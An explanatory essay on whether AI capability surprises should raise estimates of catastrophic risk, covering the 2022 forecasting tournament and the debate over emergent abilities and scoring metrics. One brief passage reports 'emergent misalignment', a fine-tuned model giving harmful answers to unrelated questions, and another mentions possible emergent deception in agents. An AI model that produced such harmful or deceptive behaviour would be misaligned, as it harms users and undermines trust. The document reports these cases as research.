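# Capability surprises in AI and what they imply for estimates of risk

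## The argument from surprise to risk

A capability surprise is an AI result that forecasters or researchers had thought unlikely, or one that arrived much earlier or later than they expected. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the strongest secondary-school mathematicians, provides a well-documented case. In 2022 a group of people with proven records as forecasters gave a probability of 2.3% to AI reaching gold-medal level there by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. Subject specialists in the same study had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

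Many people who build or study AI think results like this one should raise estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They argue that if informed people keep failing to foresee what AI can do, nobody can be confident that dangerous abilities are far away. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook chapter, gives the usual version of the argument: experts have underestimated AI for over a decade, their low forecasts leave safety researchers constantly catching up, and so unpredictability makes every other danger from AI worse. This argument moves from evidence about test scores and medals to a conclusion about a risk estimate, meaning a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by a stated date. That move takes several inferences, and a person can accept the evidence and still reject the conclusion.

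### The tournament of 2022

The Olympiad forecast comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament is useful here because the same people forecast both AI progress and the chance of an AI catastrophe.

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a year or two. The label comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting contest run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The team's best methods for pooling its members' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). Superforecasters were the top 2% of individuals, and they typically stayed there, according to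 AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Such forecasters are well calibrated, which means that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about one in ten of the events they call 10% likely comes true.

The other 80 participants were domain experts, 32 of them in AI and the rest in biological, nuclear or climate risks or in long-run threats in general. They were an unusual sample of their professions. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out two facts from the full study. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out, with 51% leaving compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

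Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote down their reasons at each stage, producing more than five million words.

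Paying people for accuracy is difficult when the question is whether humanity will exist in 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already explained that feedback comes slowly and that good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. For questions beyond 2030, the XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and those who predicted their peers more accurately scored higher.

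The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute's staff, gives these medians for events that AI causes:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
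| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

In the tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 from any cause was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Some accounts mistakenly give these figures as the risk from AI.

The exact values deserve little weight. The expert medians come from about 30 people. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, they gave answers six orders of magnitude lower if asked for odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect on tournament participants was probably smaller, but nobody had measured it. Karger said that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. The people with the best reciprocal scores also gave lower estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.088%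 among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts, though that expert figure comes from five people. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters got their better scores by predicting one another, which a small and sociable group might manage without special insight into the future.

The gap between the groups does seem solid, as does its persistence. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, neither side had materially changed the other's view. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since no result would soon prove them wrong.

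### The argument in five steps

Laid out in order, the reasoning from surprise to risk goes like this:

1. AI results have repeatedly surprised well-informed people.
2. So those people's picture of AI progress is unreliable.
3. So they should spread their forecasts over a wider range of outcomes.
4. A wider spread puts more weight on dangerous abilities arriving before safeguards against them.
5. So risk estimates should rise.

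Some XPT participants reasoned this way. One team, explaining its extinction forecasts, wrote that given "current capabilities and previous surprises" one would need great confidence in some model of intelligence to believe that general AI was still far off. Other teams also cited the poor forecasting record, but as a reason for less concern. They pointed to bold predictions of human-level AI that had not come true, and one team observed that AI development "has missed forecast attainment points before".

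Whether informed people have repeatedly been surprised depends on whose forecasts one counts. In 2026, a staff member at METR, which measures what AI agents can do, published an essay titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, citing agents that had written a web browser or a compiler better than most people expected. But when Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, pooled the AI questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, it found no overall tendency to guess too low or too high. Forecasters also sometimes overestimate progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 predicted a score of 88% on one test by the end of that year, but the result was 81%. Startling successes get more attention than roughly accurate forecasts, so anyone working from memory will probably overcount the surprises.

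Someone with a sound understanding can also be surprised. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of many unrelated events should see about one in 43 of them happen. A forecaster may also be wrong about one thing and right about the rest. Much of AI progress comes from larger models, more training data and more computation used in training. XPT superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost about $35 million, and experts about $65 million; Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he thought both would prove too low. Someone who underestimates the budget will also underestimate the resulting system, even if they correctly understand how capability depends on spending.

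If people underestimate AI progress every time, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* maintains, the natural correction is to shift the whole forecast towards faster progress rather than widen its range. Widening fits better when forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

Greater uncertainty also widens a forecast in both directions, allowing for slower progress as well as faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the trajectory of AI deeply uncertain and says that unforeseen technical limits could slow it. Suppose a forecaster expects safeguards to be ready in 2045, and her central guess for some dangerous ability is 2055. If she widens the second forecast around the same central guess, the chance that the ability arrives before the safeguards goes up. If her central guess had been 2035, the same widening would have lowered that chance, because more of the forecast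 would then fall after 2045. Wider uncertainty therefore raises the estimated risk for forecasters who expected the safeguards to come first, but lowers it for those who expected the dangerous ability to come first.

The last inference, from dangerous abilities to catastrophe, is where informed people differ most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an AI system may do something its designers never imagined and still do what they wanted, so an unexpected strategy need not lead to an unacceptable outcome. Forecasts from the XPT suggest that people can roughly agree about AI's abilities and still disagree widely about the risk. Its experts put the arrival of advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, at 2046 and its superforecasters at 2060, a modest difference beside the roughly eightfold gap in their estimates of extinction. In a survey after the tournament, the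 organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the economy to a similar degree. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which still left the groups sixfold apart.

A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Yet the two groups gave similar odds, 88% and 90% respectively, that AI would by then outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. Because they already agreed about capability, a surprise about it could hardly have closed the gap in their risk estimates.

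### Fast, abrupt and unpredictable

Discussions of surprise often conflate three claims about AI progress, each of which can be true without the others. Progress is fast if abilities improve a great deal per year, abrupt if much of the improvement comes in a short interval of time or scale, and unpredictable if people could not have foreseen it from what they knew beforehand.

Progress can be fast without being surprising. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* imagines extremely rapid development, compared its April 2025 forecasting model with the measured time horizon of coding agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The measured horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central trajectory for that scenario, and at 0.66 times the pace of a curve the group had originally published, which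 contained an error. Someone who trusted the corrected model would have expected growth about this fast.

Discussions of abruptness usually concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to score AI systems. In a typical experiment, researchers test models of different sizes on the same benchmark by few-shot prompting, which means including a few worked examples in the model's input without training it further. On some tasks, small models score no better than chance, but scores rise sharply above a certain size. Part of this pattern may come from the scoring rule. Even a real jump need not be a surprise if researchers can predict where it will occur. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes making such predictions by tying new abilities to thresholds in a model's training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts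 text during training. Developers would then know when to start testing for a dangerous skill.

Slow progress can also surprise forecasters. The same XPT participants who underestimated progress in mathematics greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be removed from the air. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the actual figure was 0.01 million.

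Speed, abruptness and unpredictability support different conclusions about risk. Speed is a reason for concern even for a forecaster who is sure that progress will be fast, because safeguards take time to build. Abruptness reduces warning time, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* notes that a model that suddenly gains a dangerous skill is harder to contain than one that approaches it along a visible path. Only unpredictability supports widening forecasts because past ones missed, and the evidence people offer for it is often evidence of speed or abruptness instead. The "Unpredictability" section of *The AI Risk Spectrum* consists mostly of results that came in above forecast, which show that progress was faster than expected. To show how sudden progress had been, an XPT team cited GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could do simple sums nobody had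 programmed into it. That example is about abruptness and doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted the arithmetic.

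## Abilities that appeared suddenly in larger models

The arithmetic results that impressed the XPT team come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The OpenAI team also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and gave all eight the same tests.

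At the time, researchers usually taught a language model a new task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Few-shot prompting skips that training. For the arithmetic tests, Brown and colleagues gave the model 50 solved problems followed by one unsolved problem, and took its continuation of the text as its answer. They tested 2,000 random problems of each kind and counted only exact answers as correct.

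| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

The first six models span a fiftyfold range of size, and none of them got even 1% of the three-digit additions right. Anyone extrapolating from that trend would have expected very little from the largest model. Memorised answers don't explain its higher score, since Brown and colleagues found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a one, also suggested that it was attempting the calculation.

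The table doesn't show how sudden the change was. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is at most three times the size of the one before it, but the largest model is 13 times the size of the second largest. Three-digit addition may have improved gradually between those two sizes. The score also depends on the prompt. With no solved examples, the largest model got 34.2% of the three-digit additions right.

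Arithmetic was also unusual among the tests Brown and colleagues ran, most of which showed fairly smooth improvement as models grew. When they rotated the letters of a word and asked for the original, scores rose in fairly even steps from 4.6% in the smallest model to 37.9% in the largest. No model recovered even 1% of words spelled backwards.

### Smooth loss and uneven abilities

Two years later, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, set jumps like this one against a quantity that hardly jumps at all. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Training loss is the model's average penalty for poor predictions:

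L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. As developers add computation, data and parameters in the right proportions, the loss falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts it by about the same percentage. Developers can fit this curve to small models and use it to predict the loss of a much larger one before they pay to train it.

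Particular abilities can improve abruptly as models grow, as *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) showed with three examples. The first was GPT-3's ability to do addition. The second was performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. The third was the success rate of Google models at writing computer programs, which rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Although 13% is a modest score, this example is the best evidence of abruptness among the three because the larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one.

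The loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities jump because it is an average over everything in the text. Three-digit sums make up a tiny part of that text, so a model could go from failing nearly all of them to solving most of them with hardly any effect on the average. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, which varies far more from day to day than seasonal averages do. They didn't claim to know when or why a given ability would jump.

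*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* argues that it is dangerous for general performance to improve predictably with scale while specific abilities appear unpredictably. The predictable improvement encourages investment in larger models, but developers can't be sure what abilities those models will have. A sudden ability to add numbers is harmless, but a harmful ability could appear the same way, and safety tests on smaller models would give no sign of it. Developers might also overlook an ability after training, because a language model accepts any input and nobody can try them all. The makers of *AI Dungeon* adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy role-playing game, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

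### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave these jumps their usual name. The paper defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it simply by extending the smaller models' scores. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above it.

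This definition requires that an ability appear abruptly and that no one could have predicted it from smaller models' scores. Someone might still have predicted it from other evidence, so an emergent ability need not have surprised everyone.

Wei and colleagues gathered examples from published work on several families of models. For a more systematic count, they used BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Two of them went through all 210 tasks by hand and labelled a task emergent only when both were confident. They admitted that "near chance" is a matter of judgement. Their lists contain:

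- 67 emergent tasks, of which 25 first rose above chance with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM, a later and larger Google model
- 58 tasks on which scores improved smoothly
- 45 tasks on which no model beat chance
- 40 tasks that fitted none of these descriptions, for instance because they had too few questions

Jumps therefore occurred on about a third of the tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) counts 137 abilities in the 2022 paper's full catalogue, including those outside BIG-bench.

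The thresholds differed between model families. Wei and colleagues measured scale mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On BIG-bench's arithmetic task, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² operations and 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA did so at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. Some prompting techniques also had thresholds. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more.

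The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It is the clearest case of scale overturning a recorded expectation. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture might be at fault, and proposed training a model of similar size that processed text in both directions. PaLM kept GPT-3's general design and scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's training computation.

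The scale at which abilities appeared also fell over time. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not, despite being smaller and trained with less computation. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be part of the reason. One team found that training models to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got the same behaviour from a model with 11 billion. A developer who rules out a dangerous ability because a model is below the known threshold is relying on a number that may soon be out of date.

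### Which tasks jump

According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-bench team scored each task for "linearity", how steadily results improve with scale, and "breakthroughness", how sharply they jump. Identifying figures of speech, naming chemical elements and a modified form of arithmetic all had high breakthroughness. The jumps disappeared when the team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, an observation that Schaeffer and colleagues later developed into a general critique. The labels also aren't entirely consistent between papers, since Wei and colleagues list the chemical elements task among those that improve smoothly.

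Wei and colleagues used the subject tags that contributors had given BIG-bench tasks to check whether some subjects were more prone to jumps. The highest shares of emergent tasks were in analogical reasoning, distinguishing the senses of a word, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Mathematics and arithmetic had fairly low shares, although the best-known early example was addition. In MMLU, performance jumped most in the humanities and social sciences, and least in science and mathematics. Wei and colleagues found no clear trend overall, so knowing a task's subject would have done little to help a forecaster predict a jump.

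Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-bench tasks. The loss is lower when a model gives those answers more probability. It fell as models grew, even among models whose scores were still close to chance, so the smaller models were improving in a way the scores did not show. But they could not use the loss to predict the scale at which scores would start to rise.

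On some tasks, performance falls as models grow and then rises again at larger sizes. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that when eleven of these tasks were tried on still larger models, performance on six began to rise again. With one solved example in the prompt, performance levelled off or recovered on every task where it had been getting worse. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, showed a similar pattern. Larger GPT-3 models repeated more falsehoods than smaller ones, but the largest Gopher model later scored more than 20% above chance on a multiple-choice version. This reversal is less clear than the others because the test format changed.

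An overall score can also conceal opposite trends. In a 2024 study described by Berti and colleagues, Wu and Lo sorted benchmark questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends cancelled out for a while, so the overall score stayed flat, then rose sharply once both turned upwards. A forecaster looking only at the overall score would have been surprised by the jump, but might have anticipated it from the two groups' separate scores.

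### What researchers concluded in 2022

Wei and colleagues concluded that further scaling might bring more emergent abilities, most likely on tasks that no model could yet do. They thought new risks might emerge in the same way. They wrote that there were few compelling explanations for the jumps, and acknowledged that some abilities might level off early or never appear.

The evidence supports only the conclusion that, for many tasks, the scores of small models were a poor guide to those of large ones. It is weaker evidence of how surprised people were, because neither Ganguli and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues compared the jumps with probabilities stated beforehand. Brown and colleagues had foreseen the general direction, though not the gains in arithmetic. They trained GPT-3 partly because they thought it plausible that few-shot learning would improve strongly with scale.

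The tasks on which every model scored at chance in 2022 included a version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. Berti and colleagues report that on ARC-AGI, a benchmark descended from it, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5%, its o1 model 13% and its o3 model 88%. Wei and colleagues were right that scores could rise steeply after staying flat. But o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and their gains came largely from extra training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and from working at length before answering, rather than from size.

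### How the meaning has widened

Berti and colleagues count planning and self-reflection among the emergent abilities of reasoning models. They point to o1's score of 83.3% on a 2024 mathematics contest, against 13.4% for GPT-4o. They also describe an experiment by Ye and colleagues on models with as few as 7 billion parameters. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and also longer answers with explicit steps, the models began to check their work and abandon approaches that failed. The change in training produced this behaviour without any increase in model size.

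The term "emergent" has also spread to agents, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt. For agents, it often describes group behavior. Berti and colleagues report an experiment in which up to 200 language-model agents, meeting in pairs, settled on a shared name for something without central coordination. A committed minority could then overturn that name, but the share of the group required ranged from about 2% to 67%, depending on the model.

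For harmful behaviour, Berti and colleagues drop model size from their definition of emergence and count any behaviour that develops without anyone training for it directly. Their main example is "emergent misalignment". After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it gave harmful answers to about 20% of unrelated questions. For the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

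Some scientists who study complex systems think all of these uses of "emergence" are too loose. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reserves the word for cases where a system reorganises so that a simpler description is enough to predict it. For example, an engineer can describe flowing water by its pressure and volume without tracking each molecule. This definition doesn't require a sudden change or a surprised observer. To show emergence in this sense, researchers would have to find the simpler organisation inside the model, and Berti and colleagues say that nobody has yet looked for it in most of the 137 abilities from 2022.

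Anyone who cites an "emergent" ability as evidence of surprise has to check what the source means by the word. A report of emergent deception in a 2026 agent may mean only that the developers did not train the agent to deceive. Smaller models may have deceived too, and someone may have predicted the behavior.

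## How the choice of metric can create a jump

In the study by Wei and colleagues, small models assigned more probability to the right answers as they grew, even while their scores stayed close to chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed a general explanation based on this kind of gap in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that a model's outputs often improve steadily with size, and that the sharp rise appears only when researchers score those outputs. A different scoring rule, applied to the same outputs, would show steady progress.

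If this argument is right, many of the jumps reflect the benchmarks more than the models, and one reason to expect dangerous abilities to arrive without warning is weaker. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models.

### Steady progress and a steep score

Exact match is a scoring rule that gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose that an answer is L tokens long, and that the model gets each token right with probability p, regardless of how it did on the others. The probability of a fully correct answer is then p multiplied by itself L times, or pᴸ. The expected number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

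| Probability of getting each token right | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first row and the second, the number of wrong tokens falls from five to one, while the exact-match success rate rises from almost zero to a third. Exact match hardly reflects what the model learned before reaching p = 0.5, because at that point the model still gets only one answer in a thousand right.

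To connect this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss on each token falls along a power law:

loss = (N/c)ᵅ

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Loss is −ln p, so p = exp(−loss), and exact match is about exp(−L × loss). With ten tokens, halving the loss from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the score from 0.03% to 1.8%, which would look flat on most graphs. The next two halvings raise it to 14% and then 37%. Under a power law, each halving requires multiplying the model's size by the same factor, so the model improves at a constant rate while its score appears to stay near zero and then rise sharply. Longer answers delay the rise. At a loss of 0.8, a model would get 45% of one-token answers right, compared with 0.03% of ten-token answers.

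Real errors aren't independent, because one mistake often leads to another. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged this, but found that assuming independence still gave curves shaped like the published ones.

Multiple-choice questions need another explanation, because the answer is a single choice rather than a long sequence. In a simple version, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, supposes that an underlying score, z = a log s + b, rises gradually with scale s, while the benchmark records only whether z has passed a threshold. The usual multiple-choice rule works this way, since it gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. If the most probable wrong option has a probability of 32%, a model that raises the right one from 30% to 34% goes from no credit to full credit. Different questions will usually pass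 the threshold at different model sizes, though, so the benchmark average jumps only if many of them pass it at about the same size.

The second cause Schaeffer and colleagues identify is that small test sets can record rare successes as zero. On a test of 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on that test, but would get about ten questions right on a test of 10,000. The flat part of a published curve may therefore be a gradual rise too small for the test to detect. Gaps between the model sizes tested, like the one between GPT-3's two largest models, also make the rise look more sudden.

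### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, which outsiders could query. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Exact-match scores rose sharply with model size when the correct answer had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved gradually with model size.

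They also generated more test problems and found that every model in the family beat chance even under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as pᴸ implies. But the family had only four publicly available sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the results can't establish how smooth the improvement was in the range where scores rose most.

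For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues mostly had to work from published scores on BIG-bench. They reasoned that a real jump in ability should appear under any sensible metric. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible jumps under a numerical test. The jumps that Wei had labelled by hand involved only 4 metrics, and more than 92% of those jumps appeared under two of them, exact match and the multiple-choice rule.

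The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of BIG-bench uses those two metrics. If most tasks used them, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues' better argument is that BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, and the jumps didn't appear under the other metrics.

The numerical test divides the gap between a model family's best and worst scores by the typical change in score from one model size to the next. Berti and colleagues object that the cut-off of 100 is very strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call the last increase a jump.

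LaMDA was an exception among the other model families because BIG-bench had published its outputs. LaMDA's scores on some tasks had jumped under the multiple-choice rule, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answer.

In a third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce abrupt gains in image models, where researchers had not reported any, by changing the metric. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar results with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly.

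This experiment shows that a metric can create a jump, but it can't show that every published jump arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues limited their claim to some of the reported cases and wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities. They also warned that with more than 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, a few apparent jumps might occur by chance.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

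One way to check the explanation is to use its formula to infer per-digit accuracy from the exact-match scores. If each answer in GPT-3's three-digit addition test had three digits with independent errors, the smallest model got about 11% of individual digits right, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 21%, the 13-billion one 44% and the largest 93%. This rise is less dramatic than under exact match but still uneven. The implied loss per digit fell by 28% over the first fiftyfold increase in size, then by almost half when the size doubled. Under a single power law, the fiftyfold increase would have reduced the loss by a larger percentage than the doubling did. Assuming longer answers gives the same percentage falls. The calculation is rough, because errors in addition are not independent and the smallest model's score is based on three correct answers, but it suggests that exact match exaggerated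 a real acceleration.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) poses a more direct challenge. The team, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on different amounts of the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then plotted scores on twelve benchmarks against training loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

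On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues tested whether scoring rules explained the flat stretch on the two examination benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. They replaced accuracy with the probability the model assigned to the correct option, which can change continuously. This probability also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold.

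The Brier score did improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement doesn't show that the models knew any answers. On a four-option question, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability. By this standard, Du and colleagues think only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored. That conclusion depends on their guess about how Schaeffer's team had adjusted its Brier scores for the number of options.

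They make a similar objection to another continuous measure, the probability of the correct answer by itself. During training, a model may give more probability to correct and incorrect options alike, because it is learning what answers look like in general. The measure would then rise smoothly even though the model was no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A smooth curve is therefore useful evidence only if the quantity it plots is related to performance on the task.

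The curves that Du and colleagues found bend at the threshold and then climb gradually, so they are not evidence of a sudden jump. They also show a long stretch in which task performance gives no sign that improvement is near. Training loss could provide that sign, but the threshold loss of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text and their way of dividing it into tokens. Finding the threshold also requires training a model past it.

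Some other examples of persistent jumps are less convincing. Berti and colleagues cite French-to-English translation, where performance rose suddenly under BLEU, a metric that gives partial credit for runs of words shared with a reference translation. But Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that BLEU can fall sharply when a model's error rate rises only slightly. Even a perfect three-word translation can score zero, because it contains no run of four words.

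Stronger evidence comes from training the same model many times. Training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", and most studies of scale train only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned to handle longer numbers and a group that had not. A graph of score against size could therefore show a sudden breakthrough or a nearly straight line, depending on the seed.

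Zhao and colleagues then replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst token in each answer, and the two groups remained. They found the same pattern when they reset the final layers of a 500-million-parameter language model 80 times and trained each version on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up a tenth of the mixture, some versions scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format, and others scored at least as well as guessing. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reliably scored at least as well as guessing.

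On this account, each model either learns the skill or fails to, but the *probability* of learning it rises gradually with size, so both sides of the dispute are partly right. A forecaster who knew that probability could say how likely the next model was to learn the skill, but not whether it would. Estimating the probability means training many models of each size, which is far too expensive for the largest ones.

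In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models as such a skill appeared. They studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, saved at many points during training, with ten seeds for each size. The tasks included repeating a sequence and completing a pattern. Each answer was a single token, so the pᴸ effect could not arise. The researchers tracked the answer's probability directly and found that it stayed very low, then rose abruptly between one saved version of the model and the next.

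The jump came when the model learned which parts of the preceding text to use for its predictions. Components called attention heads determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the version of the model from just before it, the earlier version recovered most of the missing performance. Larger models learned these attention patterns earlier in training and more reliably.

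These were tiny models and narrow tasks, and the jumps occurred during training rather than between model sizes. It isn't clear how often something similar causes jumps on broad benchmarks, which may combine thousands of small skills learned at different times. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang studied more than 5,000 publicly available models and found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. But pooling so many models may have averaged out jumps in individual model families.

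*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the mechanisms within models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

### Examples in the prompt

Most tests of emergent abilities use few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt. Lu and colleagues proposed that a model may improve on these tests because it has become better at learning from the examples, an explanation that has little to do with scoring. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four families of models on 22 tasks without such examples, and the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two. One exception tested knowledge of Hindu mythology, which a model can memorise, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words.

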